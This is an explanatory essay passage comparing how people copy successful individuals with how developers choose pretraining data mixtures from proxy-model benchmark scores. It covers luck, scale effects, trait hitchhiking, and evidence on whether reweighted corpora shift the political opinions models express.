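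Like the boat, a benchmark average is a proxy, in this case for what developers care about, but it can mislead for different reasons. The captain with the large boat gains from being copied, so he has a motive to make the sign misleading. Most people who write web pages have never heard of the benchmarks and gain nothing when a model trains on their text. With data mixtures, the pressure on the measure comes from the learner's search for a high score. The apprentice chooses among perhaps ten captains, so a mistaken rule can only lead her to one of them. A solver searches every possible mixture for the best score, so it will find any gap between the score and real usefulness that raises the score.

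Developers can measure the results more directly than the apprentice can, by giving the model tests that played no part in choosing the text. This takes an afternoon rather than ten years at sea. BETR's developers discovered the reversal this way. The check works only for things that somebody has thought to test, and so far developers have mostly held out tests of the same abilities as the tests they used to choose the text.

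## Noise, luck and scale

Even a good benchmark suite can favor the wrong mixture. Some of the differences between the proxy models' scores are due to chance, and others would shrink or reverse in a larger model. People who copy successful individuals face both problems.

### How lucky is the winner?

Two proxy models trained on the same mixture get different scores because they start from different random parameters and see the texts in a different order. When a developer compares many mixtures and picks the top scorer, that mixture is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too.

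Suppose the true quality of mixtures follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and noise in each run adds an error of the same typical size. Half of the variance in scores is then noise, so on average half of the top-scoring mixture's lead over the mean is luck.

| Mixtures compared | Runs per mixture | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
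| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Comparing more mixtures finds a better one, but the winner's score overstates its quality by more. Running 100 mixtures four times each takes 400 runs and finds a winner almost as good as the one found by running 1,000 mixtures once each, with a score that overstates its quality much less.

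In this example the top scorer is still the best bet, because the noise is the same size for every mixture and follows a bell curve. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) reviews models in which the top scorer isn't the best bet. In one, published by James March in 1991, many firms compete for first place, some with better average results and others with more variable ones. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average.

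In Denrell and Liu's 2012 model, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early success feeds on itself, for example through word of mouth. Competitors differ more in this feedback than in merit, so the very top performers are mostly those with early luck and strong feedback. Competitors just below the top have the highest expected merit.

Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the American singles charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the Top 20 had a predicted average peak of only 40 to 45 for their next single. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single, so a record company would do better to sign them. Anyone who copied the style of the Top 20 acts would be copying people whose success depended unusually heavily on luck.

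Proxy models lack the feedback that produces this reversal, because each trains separately and a lucky score doesn't bring it more training or better text. A weak form of feedback can arise when developers reuse old mixture weights, since a topic that got a large weight by chance keeps its advantage over the other topics in later mixtures.

March's result about variable competitors has a closer counterpart in the solver, which compares the predicted scores of many mixtures, including ones that no proxy was trained on. Predictions are least reliable for mixtures far from the tested ones, and a mixture with an unreliable prediction is more likely to rank first than a well-tested mixture of the same quality. The solver therefore tends to pick mixtures whose scores the formula overestimates.

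### Two rules for copying success

The rule a copier follows also affects how much luck misleads her. *Two success-biased social learning strategies* (Baldini, 2013) compares two rules. With "Imitate the Best", a learner looks at a sample of people and copies the most successful one. With "Compare Means", she averages the payoffs of the people who follow each practice and adopts the practice with the higher average. Both rules can do worse than copying someone at random.

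Imitate the Best does worst when a poor practice sometimes yields a very high payoff. Suppose a safe practice always yields 60, while a risky one yields 100 a fifth of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 20. A learner sees five people using each. There is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of the five risk-takers gets 100, in which case she copies the risky practice. A random copier would do so half the time. If the learner sees ten people using each practice, the chance rises to 89%, so more information makes her more likely to choose the worse practice.

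Compare Means is less affected by a single lucky result, but it does worst when the best practice is already common. Crema and Lake (2015) explain in *Cultural Incubators and Spread of Innovation* that the rule reduces each practice to its average and so ignores how many people follow it.

Suppose 80% of people follow practice A, which is slightly better than B, and a learner using Compare Means looks at five people. There is a 33% chance that all five follow A, in which case she adopts it. Otherwise she almost always sees both practices. If payoffs are so noisy that A has the higher average only 60% of the time, her total chance of adopting A is 33% + 0.6 × 67% = 73%, compared with 80% if she copied a random person. Compare Means would match random copying only if A had the higher average about 70% of the time. If only 20% of people followed A, the same rule would raise its share to 40%.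 With payoffs this noisy, Compare Means therefore helps a good practice spread while it is rare but reduces its share once it is common.

Imitate the Best has the opposite weakness. Crema and Lake simulated a single innovator with a better practice among people who all followed a worse one. The better practice had an average payoff of 3 and the worse one an average of 1, and everyone's results varied by chance. With a standard deviation of 1, the luckiest of ten people following the worse practice gets about 2.5 on average, which is less than the innovator usually gets. The luckiest of 150 gets more than 3.6. In larger groups, learners were therefore more likely to copy a lucky follower of the worse practice and lose the innovation.

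In a longer simulation with 1,000 people, small improvements kept appearing for 1,000 rounds. When payoffs had no noise, copying the best person worked far better than the alternatives, and the more people each learner could see, the better. When payoffs were noisy, learning stayed fastest in groups of intermediate size. Once the noise was more than about 1.5 times the size of an improvement, learners with a large sample did better to pick one person at random and copy them only if their payoff was higher. Crema and Lake compare the problem to survivorship bias in finance, where investors judge a strategy by the funds that did well.

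The simplest way to use a swarm of proxy models is to take the mixture of the best one, which is Imitate the Best. Chen and colleagues compared this method with mixing laws using 128 proxies, and the log-linear law produced a better mixture. The law uses every run, good or bad, so one lucky score has limited influence. Extra runs make the law's coefficients more accurate, whereas under Imitate the Best they add more chances for a fluke.

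Fitting a law is closer to Compare Means and shares some of its weakness. Compare Means makes no allowance for whether an average comes from one person or four. Similarly, the solver makes no allowance for predictions being less certain for mathematics-heavy mixtures than for ordinary ones. The final mixture probably contains far more mathematical web text than most of the proxies' mixtures, because those were drawn around the natural distribution.

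### When nobody sees the failures

Both of Baldini's rules assume that learners see a fair sample of results, but in many areas of life they see mainly the successes. Hirshleifer and Plotkin (2021), in *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits*, give the example of 1,000 start-ups, of which 999 fail and one becomes as large as Google. People talk about the successful one for years and hardly notice the failures.

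In their model, firms decide one after another whether to take on the same kind of risky project. The project is either good or bad, and each firm judges it by earlier firms' results. Suppose a good project succeeds 60% of the time and a bad one 40%. Success earns 1 and failure costs 1, so a bad project loses 0.2 on average. Firms start out 60% confident that the project is good. If they can see every result, they are certain to abandon a bad project eventually.

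Now suppose firms see every success but only a third of the failures, and don't allow for the ones they miss. If 100 firms take on a bad project, 40 succeed and 60 fail, but the others see 40 successes and 20 failures. The project appears to succeed two thirds of the time, which is more often than a good one does. The model then gives a 50% chance that firms keep adopting the bad project forever. This can happen whenever failures are less than two thirds as visible as successes. Firms that allowed for the missing results would eventually choose correctly, because a missing result is evidence of failure.

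This problem hardly arises inside a developer's own swarm, because the developer has every proxy's score. Low-scoring runs are as useful for fitting the law as high-scoring ones, since they show which domains are harmful or which ones the model needs.

A developer who adopts another organization's published mixture is in a position more like that of the firms. Papers about mixing methods usually present the recipe that worked, so she can't tell how many others its makers tried and dropped, or how many teams had poor results with something similar. The bias is probably milder than for start-ups, since she can test the mixture with little compute before using it. But if she uses it as the starting point for her swarm, some of the bias may stay in the result.

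### Success that belongs to someone else

Copying a successful person may not bring the same success, even when that success is real and fully visible. Crema and Lake give the example of a hunter who judges an arrowhead by how much prey its owner catches. The catch also depends on the owner's bow, strength, skill and knowledge of the animals, so an arrowhead that works very well for its owner may be useless to the hunter who copies it.

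People seem to make some allowance for this. The talk abstract *Success-Biased Social Learning* reports an experiment in which learners adjusted how they copied a successful model based on how similar and relevant the model seemed, rather than imitating it blindly.

A developer who uses proxies is in a similar situation, because the successful proxy and the large model that copies its mixture differ greatly. To measure how much this matters, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, a proxy and a one-billion-parameter target, on the same mixtures. They compared the proxies' ranking of the mixtures with the targets' ranking using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

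The correlation was about 0.73 for proxies with one million parameters and about 0.89 or more for those with at least 15 million. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the smallest proxies rank about 77% of all pairs of mixtures correctly and the larger ones about 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures cover both good and bad mixtures. The leading candidates lie closer together, so proxies probably misrank them more often.

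The result appeared to contradict RegMix, which recommended one-million-parameter proxies. Chen and colleagues found in RegMix's public code that its "1M" model has closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also did well in their own test.

Training a proxy again with different random parameters averages out the luck of a single run, but it can't remove a bias that all proxies share. If small models benefit less from difficult mathematics than large ones do, every small proxy will give too low an estimate of its value for a large model. In a model of repeated selection, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found that when luck carries over from one round to the next, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall as selection continues. This doesn't happen when luck is new in each round. A shared bias acts like luck that carries over, and a search that relies entirely on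 the proxies will select mixtures that the bias favors.

Developers can respond by trusting the proxies less. Olmix does this by penalizing mixtures that move away from the natural distribution. Chen and colleagues tested this by solving for the mixture without a penalty and with penalty strengths of 0.01 and 0.05. The mixture without a penalty necessarily had the best predicted score, and the one with the stronger penalty had the worst. But when they trained one-billion-parameter models on the mixtures, the stronger penalty gave the best real score. They attribute this to errors in the fitted law and in the step from proxy to target.

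The earlier example with code and stories shows why caution can have so little effect on the predicted score. Without a penalty, the best share of code was 80%, with a predicted score of 0.977 bits-per-byte. If the available text is half code and half stories, a penalty of 0.05 lowers the best share to about 68%. The predicted score worsens only to 0.979, because the curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. That difference of 0.002 is much smaller than the prediction's error, so it is worth accepting to stay closer to mixtures tested with the proxies.

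The best penalty strength was the largest that Chen and colleagues tried, so a stronger penalty might do better. The test doesn't show that the natural distribution is a good mixture in itself. It may help only because the swarm was drawn around it, which makes predictions near it more reliable. In human populations, a common practice can be common because it has survived earlier rounds of copying by payoff, unlike the web's large share of political pages, and this gives a cautious learner a better reason to stay with it.

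### When the amount of data changes

A practice can also stop working because conditions change. Bossan (2013), in *The evolution of social learning*, explains a simple model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers. Some people work out the right behavior for themselves, with a small chance *ε* of error, and the rest, a share *x*, copy a random member of the previous generation. The environment stays the same from one generation to the next with probability *q*. If it changes, the old behavior becomes wrong. A copier may have copied another copier, so her information can be many generations old. Adding up all the possible chains gives her chance of being right:

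(1 − *ε*)(1 − *x*)*q* / (1 − *qx*)

With *ε* = 5% and *q* = 90%, a copier is right 85% of the time if one person in ten copies, 78% if half do, and 45% if nine in ten do. People who learn for themselves are right 95% of the time however many others copy, but learning takes them more effort. Rogers's copiers choose whom to copy at random, but old payoffs can mislead payoff-biased copiers in the same way.

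For a training mixture, the most important change between the proxy runs and the final run is the increase in the amount of text. Many methods assume rank invariance, meaning that a mixture that beats another in a small run will also beat it in a large one. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, from July 2026, reports cases in which the ranking of domains in small runs reversed with ten times as much data. When curves fitted to the small runs for Stack Exchange and Hacker News text were extended to the larger scale, the actual losses contradicted the predicted trends.

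Rankings can change with scale even when every domain follows a smooth curve. Suppose the avoidable loss on code is 1/√*n* after *n* billion tokens of code, and on stories it is 0.5/*n*^¼ after *n* billion tokens of stories. After three billion tokens of each, doubling the code lowers its loss by 0.169, and doubling the stories lowers theirs by 0.060. After a trillion tokens of each, the gains are 0.009 for code and 0.014 for stories. Adding code would therefore help more in a small run, and adding stories would help more in a large one. In Dai and Zheng's theory, the noise in rare skills fades at a different speed in each domain, which allows this kind of reversal. In principle, a developer could predict it from small runs, but such predictions can be unreliable, as the failed curves for Stack Exchange and Hacker News show.

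The July 2026 researchers are promoting their own method, which adjusts the mixture weights while a single model trains. They report that it matched RegMix's average accuracy with 0.8% of the training compute. That model is a proxy, so the method avoids the fitted curves, but the mixture it finds still has to be transferred to a larger model.

Their finding does not necessarily conflict with the rank correlation of 0.89, because the two tests changed different things. Chen and colleagues trained both proxies and targets on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the amount of text grew in proportion to model size. They also ranked whole mixtures by average benchmark score, and a mixture can keep its rank while the value of single domains within it changes. The high correlation is good evidence that mixture rankings hold from 30 million to one billion parameters, but the evidence is weaker for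 the step to the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion.

The best strictness for a data filter can depend heavily on the training budget. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tests BETR, which selects pages that resemble benchmark questions. With a budget of 10²⁰ operations, roughly enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on 17 billion tokens, the best filter kept only the top 3% of the text. With 10²³ operations, enough for a seven-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens, the best filter kept the top 30%. A developer who chose the filter using the small runs would throw away nine tenths of the text that the large run could use.

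This is probably because a short run never exhausts the best-matched pages, whereas in a long run the model learns most of what they contain and then gains more from variety. Small tests would then tend to favor mixtures that are too narrow, and Olmix's caps and penalty both push toward broader ones.

Developers can check for such shifts by repeating the comparison at several sizes and looking for mixture weights that drift steadily as the runs grow. This gives them an advantage over most human copiers, who see a practice work at one scale and in one place. But the check takes too much compute at large sizes, where it would be most useful. Confirming the best mixture for a 32-billion-parameter model would mean repeating weeks of pretraining for each candidate.

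## How copying the successful changes other values

A developer can avoid all these errors and find a mixture that improves the large model's scores, yet still change the model in ways nobody tested. Similarly, people who copy someone successful may choose the right person for the right reason and still pick up that person's other habits.

### Hitchhiking, step by step

The tutorial *Model 4*, which supplied the copying recursion, then gives each person a second trait. Everyone still follows practice A or practice B, and followers of A earn 10% more. Everyone also has habit X or habit Y, which doesn't affect their earnings. The simulation starts with 10,000 people, about 1% of whom follow A, and runs for 150 generations.

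At the start, each person's habit is set to match their practice (X with A, Y with B) with a probability of 0.9, called the linkage. Otherwise, a coin toss decides the habit. So 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of A's followers have habit X, compared with 5% of B's followers. Since nearly everyone follows B, only about 6% of the population has X.

Newcomers choose whom to copy as before, but they now take over both traits. They pay no attention to X, yet it comes along because 95% of followers of A have it. If a share *p* of people follow A, the share with X is

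0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.9*p*

so X gains 0.9 percentage points for every point that A gains. By the end nearly everyone follows A, and about 95% have X. The result varies slightly between runs because of chance.

Hitchhiking needs both the linkage and the difference in earnings. In the tutorial, when the linkage is zero, X only drifts up and down at random while A takes over. When the linkage is kept but followers of A and B earn the same, neither trait spreads.

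The tutorial leaves open whether a harmful habit can hitchhike too, as an exercise for the reader. The table answers this for the same starting shares, ignoring chance. In the last two columns, habit X lowers its bearers' earnings by 1% or 5%.

| Generation | X is harmless | X costs 1% | X costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 8.9% | 4.1% |
| 40 | 33.2% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
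| 60 | 72.9% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| 80 | 90.9% | 81.6% | 14.1% |
| 100 | 94.4% | 86.0% | 9.0% |
| 150 | 95.0% | 80.8% | 0.9% |

A slightly harmful habit spreads to most of the population and then declines very slowly. People who combine practice A with the alternative habit Y earn the most, but they are so rare at first that they need hundreds of generations to take over. A habit that reduces earnings by 5% never spreads far, because these people overtake those who have it while A is still spreading.

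### Evidence that useless traits travel

The color of the virtual arrowheads in Mesoudi and O'Brien's experiment did not affect the score. In the first phase, 76% to 88% of participants, depending on the round, chose to copy the most successful earlier player. Color then correlated with the other features about as strongly as those features did with one another, so people had copied it along with the useful parts of the design.

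This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the game made participants copy a whole design in that phase. Later they could look at a groupmate's design and copy only the parts they wanted. Most correlations rose again, including most of those with color, but these figures come from just 18 people, and only one correlation passed a strict statistical test. The solitary phase shows why a useless trait might stay once someone has it. In the first season, participants changed the color on about 15% of hunts, and the length, width and thickness on about 34% each. They had little reason to change the color, because doing so never improved their score.

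Traits can also spread together when nobody copies the successful. In *The Cultural Transmission of Great Basin Projectile-Point Technology II* (2008), the same researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones. Copying a random person or the most common design linked the features about as strongly as copying the best hunter did. Copying whole designs is enough to keep traits together, and success only determines which combination spreads.

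People rarely copy everything about someone. *Cultural linkage* (Yeh, Fogarty and Kandler, 2019) simulates 1,000 people with five traits each, where links between traits can form and break. A learner chooses a partner, preferring high earners, then picks one trait at random and copies it along with every trait the partner has linked to it. The learner can see how much the partner earns in total, but not which trait is responsible. The researchers gave one innovator the best variant of a valuable trait and a rare variant of another trait, and tracked whether the rare variant spread too.

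When links were common, a useless variant reached a majority in a large proportion of runs. Harmful variants did so less often, especially the more harmful ones. After the valuable trait had spread, people kept trying new variants, and the useless one fell back to its usual level. Harmful variants disappeared faster, because by then they caused most of the remaining differences in earnings.

Something similar probably happened when farming spread into regions where people foraged, and pottery styles spread with it. In *Postmarital residence rules and transmission pathways in cultural hitchhiking*, Carrignon, Crema and colleagues (2024) simulated farmers and foragers who marry into each other's communities. How far the useless traits spread with farming depended on who moved at marriage, whether the newcomers learned again afterward, and from whom. Among the Luo in Kenya, for example, women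 learn pottery from their mothers-in-law or senior co-wives after they marry.

### When people copy the standard too

Hitchhiking ends when the useful trait has spread to everyone. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson describe a runaway process that may not end, because people copy the standard of success along with the trait. For example, the footballer's fans in *Model 4* might copy his liking for tattoos as well as his tattoos. The next generation then admires people with more tattoos, copies them, and acquires an even stronger liking for tattoos. The tutorial mentions yam growing in Micronesia as a possible real case.

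A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows when the process stops. Suppose tattoos cover 10% of the average person's skin, but people most admire those with 20%. In each generation, copying closes half the gap between average and admired coverage. People with more tattoos tend to like tattoos more, so each one-point rise in average coverage raises the admired coverage by *b* points.

If *b* is 0, the standard stays fixed and coverage settles at 20%. If *b* is 0.5, the standard rises as people approach it, and the two meet at 30%. If *b* is 1, the gap never closes, and coverage rises by five points every generation until it reaches 100%. When *b* is below 1, the total rise is the original gap divided by 1 − *b*.

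*Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* notes that Boyd and Richerson thought harmful traits could spread widely if people copy the successful strongly enough. But in the model in *The Logic of Fashion Cycles*, people pass on preferences as well as traits, and fashions rise and fall as a result.

For a training mixture, the standard is the benchmark suite. Raising the weight of science pages doesn't add science questions to the suite, so *b* is zero while a developer computes a single mixture. But *b* could rise above zero from one model to the next. Olmo 3's developers dropped tests that were too noisy on small models. If small models train on more and more science and code, tests of those subjects may be the ones that give a clear signal, and a suite built from them would favor still more science and code. The same could happen if developers use an earlier model to rate pages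 or write test questions. A developer could check this conjecture by comparing the suites for successive models.

### When selfishness pays

Copying the successful can also spread a trait that causes their success but harms everyone else. Suppose five people can each keep 10 points or put them into a common fund, which doubles the points and divides them equally among the five. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 20 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 10. But if three contribute, the fund gives everyone 12 points, so the contributors have 12 and the other two have 22. Contributors who copy the top earners stop contributing, and the group's average falls toward 10.

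Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, tested this with 200 people, mostly students, in two sessions a month apart. In the first session, groups of five played several games of 20 rounds each. Before each decision, participants could pay a small fee to see what others in their group had done or earned in the previous round. They overwhelmingly looked at either the choices of all four others or the choices and earnings of two. Most people stuck to one kind of information across different games.

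For the second session, the researchers sorted 160 of the participants into 16 groups who had looked at choices, 8 groups who had looked at earnings, and 8 mixed groups. One game was a dilemma like the one above, with some random variation in the payoffs. Groups that looked at choices cooperated significantly more than groups that looked at earnings (*P* = 0.013), and earned more. Mixed groups fell in between.

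The researchers sorted people by an existing habit, so the two groups might also have differed in some other way, such as generosity. The first round is evidence against this. Before anyone had information about others, the cooperation rate was 36% among those who looked at choices and 35% among those who looked at earnings. The rates diverged only once people could react to what they saw. People who looked at earnings tended to switch when the opposite choice had clearly paid others more. Contributors who looked at choices were more likely to keep contributing the more contributors they saw. A simulation with simplified versions of these reactions reproduced the difference between the groups.

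People can also learn to be selfish without copying others. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), who studied why cooperation often declines in such experiments, point out that players usually see their own earnings too, and may cooperate less over time because they learn what earns more. This could lower cooperation in every group, but it doesn't explain why groups that started out alike diverged. It is also unclear how far the result applies outside the laboratory. Van den Berg and colleagues cite a study of 14 Indian villages that found no sign of people copying either the successful or the majority. They reply that its analysis assumed everyone learns the same way, which could hide two groups with different learning habits.

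The counterpart in a mixture would be text that raises the scores because of a trait that is unwelcome elsewhere. For example, bits-per-byte rewards a model for giving one answer a high probability, and training on text that states answers firmly might help with this. If the model also answers firmly when people ask about matters on which the evidence is divided, the firmness isn't a hitchhiker, because it helped raise the score. A developer can remove a hitchhiker by separating the useful pages from the rest, without necessarily lowering the scores, but removing a trait that helps with the tests lowers them.

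### A worked mixture

A made-up corpus has three domains: science, politics and everything else. A developer raises the weight of science because it improves the scores, and takes most of the added weight from politics. Some documents take a side on a disputed question, such as whether to tax carbon emissions.

| | Science | Politics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the mixture before | 20% | 30% | 50% |
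| Share of the mixture after | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Documents that take a side | 2% | 60% | 10% |
| Of these, documents in favor | 80% | 50% | 60% |

Before the change, the share of documents that take a side is 0.20 × 2% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.50 × 10% = 23.4%. After the change, it is 0.50 × 2% + 0.10 × 60% + 0.40 × 10% = 11.0%. Multiplying each term by the share in favor gives the number of documents on each side.

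| Per 1,000 documents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Take a side | 234 | 110 |
| In favor | 123 | 62 |
| Opposed | 111 | 48 |
| Share in favor among those that take a side | 52.6% | 56.4% |

The mixture contains fewer opinion documents, and those that remain lean further toward the tax. The number in favor fell by half while their share rose, so the two changes are easy to confuse. If only the volume had changed, the 110 remaining documents would have split as before, with 58 in favor and 52 opposed. The actual split is 62 to 48. The smaller volume therefore removed 65 documents in favor and 59 opposed, and the change in balance moved four documents from opposed to in favor.

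The balance shifted even though the developer didn't edit any documents or prefer one side. It shifted because political pages, which are evenly split in this example, fell from 77% of the opinionated documents to 55%, and the rest came from domains that lean toward the tax. If only 40% of the political documents had favored the tax, the same change would have raised the share of opinionated documents in favor from a 45% minority to a 51% majority.

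The arithmetic is the same as in the hitchhiking model, except that a domain's weight replaces the share of people who follow a practice, and the trait is "takes a side" or "favors the tax". The change in the share of documents that take a side is each domain's change in weight times its share of such documents, summed over all domains: 0.30 × 2% − 0.20 × 60% − 0.10 × 10% = −12.4 percentage points. The linkage is the difference between domains in how many documents take a side and which side they take. If every domain had the same proportion of opinionated documents and the same balance of opinion, changing the weights would affect neither figure.

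A model trained on fewer documents that take a side has less material on both sides of the argument and may describe them less well. A shift in the balance of those documents could change which side the model takes when it does take one. If it repeated opinions in proportion to its training text, it would favor the tax in 56 of 100 answers that take a side, instead of 53. A real model may amplify this difference or not reflect it at all, so finding out how its expressed values change requires measurements on real corpora and models.

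### One round or many

Hitchhiking in a population builds up over many generations. In the simulation, one round of copying raises the share of habit X by less than a tenth of a percentage point at first, and by about two points when the habit is spreading fastest. A developer sets the mixture for a model once, so hitchhiking seems to have little chance to build up.

But a single change of weights can be large. Chen and colleagues' mixtures raised the share of code files from 2.2% to 18.7% or 27.7%. A practice with a 10% advantage would take about 24 to 30 generations to spread that much through a population. Changes to the mixture don't compound, though, because diminishing returns stop a domain's weight from growing indefinitely. Computing the mixture again with the same texts and tests gives roughly the same weights, so the traits that came with them shift no further.

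Developers can add more rounds in two ways. They can reuse old weights, so an earlier balance between topics persists in later mixtures, though it doesn't grow by itself. They can also train later models on text that earlier models wrote, which adds the earlier models' leanings to the data supply.

The tax example gives a rough idea of how far this could go. Changing the weights raised the share in favor by 3.7 points. Suppose each new model reproduces the balance of its training text exactly, the previous model writes half of the opinionated text available for the next corpus, and each new mixture adds 3.7 points. The share in favor then rises from 52.6% to 56.4% and 58.2%, and levels off at about 60%. If the previous model wrote nine tenths of the opinionated text, the share would level off at about 90%. The total shift is the first shift divided by the share of opinionated text that people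 write. This is the same formula as for the tattoos, with the share of model-written text in place of *b*.

These assumptions are crude. The added lean would probably shrink as the domains became more alike, and developers may filter out text by earlier models or add text that leans the other way. In human populations, useless traits also fade because people go on experimenting and learning from others after the useful trait has spread. The closest equivalent for a language model is post-training, when it learns again from different examples. This is somewhat like a potter who marries into another village and loses her old style only if her mother-in-law teaches her a new one. Post-training covers some subjects much more thoroughly than others, so the lean may persist in the subjects it covers least.

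## Evidence on whether mixtures shift expressed values

The carbon tax example assumed that a model expresses opinions in the same proportions as its training data. To find out what real models do, researchers would train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one on the natural distribution and the other on a mixture a solver chose for its benchmark scores. They would then give both models the same post-training, ask them the same questions about politics, morality and everyday advice, and compare the answers.

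### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the values expressed by models trained on natural and optimized data mixtures. Chen and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on the natural distribution and on their optimized mixtures, but they compared the models only in bits-per-byte, on the tasks they had optimized for. Li and colleagues, who weight errors in some domains more heavily, warn in their October 2026 ethics statement that a model may inherit biases from its training text and that reweighting may change the influence of those biases, "which is not evaluated in this study".

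The choice of target can change the selected text a great deal. *DAiSy* (2026) compares its method of selecting text during training with a simpler selector that picks text resembling a target. When the target was a set of benchmark questions, 17.6% of the tokens the simpler selector picked were Chinese, compared with 0.1% when the target was a collection of high-quality web pages. Nobody checked whether the resulting models differed in outlook, so the evidence on that is only indirect. Some studies compare the opinions in real corpora with those of the models trained on them, and others add or remove particular kinds of text.

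### Political text in real corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three families of models whose training texts hardly overlap: Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). They drew random samples of 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each pretraining corpus, excluding the code and mathematics sections. Two language models then labeled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Olmo 3's main pretraining mix is called Dolma 3, and Dolmino 3 is a smaller, more selective mix for a short stage afterward.

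| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers for Olmo 3's post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers for Olmo 3's post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

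All six lean left. The true ratios may be higher, because the labeling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in tests on hand-labeled texts. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets in three of the pretraining corpora, also shows a left lean.

Next, Ceron and colleagues measured stances on eight policy issues, such as expanding social welfare or restricting migration. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus has a stance of

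(*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*)

so 300 documents in favor and 100 against give 0.5. For the models, they used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement is that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model responded to every statement in 72 wordings, 30 times each, and its stance also falls between −1 and 1.

Across the eight issues, the models' stances correlate with those of their training texts at 0.88 on average. For Olmo 3, the correlation is above 0.9 at every stage, from the pretrained model to the finished assistant. For Pythia, it is 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many answers that didn't fit the question.

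The figure of 0.88 says less about mixtures than it seems to, because it compares issues rather than mixtures. It shows that models take the strongest stances on the issues where their texts do, and hardly any on law and order, where most of the texts hardly lean. But the four pretraining corpora also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average. A model must therefore agree closely with corpora it never trained on. If its stances correlate at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the mathematics of correlation puts the model's correlation with the other corpus between

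0.88 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.71

and 0.98, which is the same expression with a plus sign. Swapping one corpus for the other might have produced nearly the same model. Ceron and colleagues themselves describe the result as an association and not a causal effect.

Comparing the corpora gives more direct evidence. All four lean the same way on every issue, but some lean more strongly than others. The Pile and RefinedWeb differ significantly from both Olmo 3 corpora on open foreign policy and liberal economic policy. The Pile also differs from Dolma 3 on social welfare and social liberalism. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation changes how strongly a corpus leans on some issues but doesn't change the direction.

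Benchmark-driven weights may have contributed to those differences, but we can't tell from these data. Dolma 3 was built by different people than the other two corpora, at a different time and with different filters. Isolating the effect of the weights would require comparing the Dolma 3 mix with the 9.31-trillion-token pool it came from, which holds the same documents in other proportions, but Ceron and colleagues sampled only the mix. They also left out code and mathematics, the domains that gained the most from optimization and probably contain the least opinion.

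By their counts, about 6.0% of Dolma 3 documents lean left or right, compared with 4.5% in RefinedWeb. This suggests that topic weights favoring science and software didn't leave Olmo 3's training data with less political opinion than an ordinary web corpus. Mixture weights apply equally to every page in a domain, whereas quality classifiers score pages individually. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines how such classifiers handle African American Language, which appears in as few as 0.007% of documents in pretraining corpora.

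### Changing the text on purpose

Experiments can establish cause. In an early one, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news outlets and from Reddit. They first removed potentially hateful content to avoid creating hateful models. Before and after this training, they gave the models the political compass test, which has 62 statements and produces a social and an economic score between −10 and 10.

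Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64, on a 20-point scale. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

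Feng and colleagues also trained RoBERTa and four partisan versions of it to detect hate speech. Their overall accuracy on one test ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%. But the version trained on left-leaning news correctly recognized 89.9% of hate speech cases about Black people, compared with 88.0% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. For cases about white people, the right-leaning Reddit version scored 86.9% and the left-leaning Reddit version 85.1%. These gaps are small, but the overall accuracy hid them, and an average over a benchmark suite can hide such differences too.

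A larger and more recent experiment separates the effect of a text's subject from that of its source. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) began with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese. They continued pretraining separate versions, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news articles that followed government scripts, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They then gave each version the same kind of English post-training and asked it in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions.

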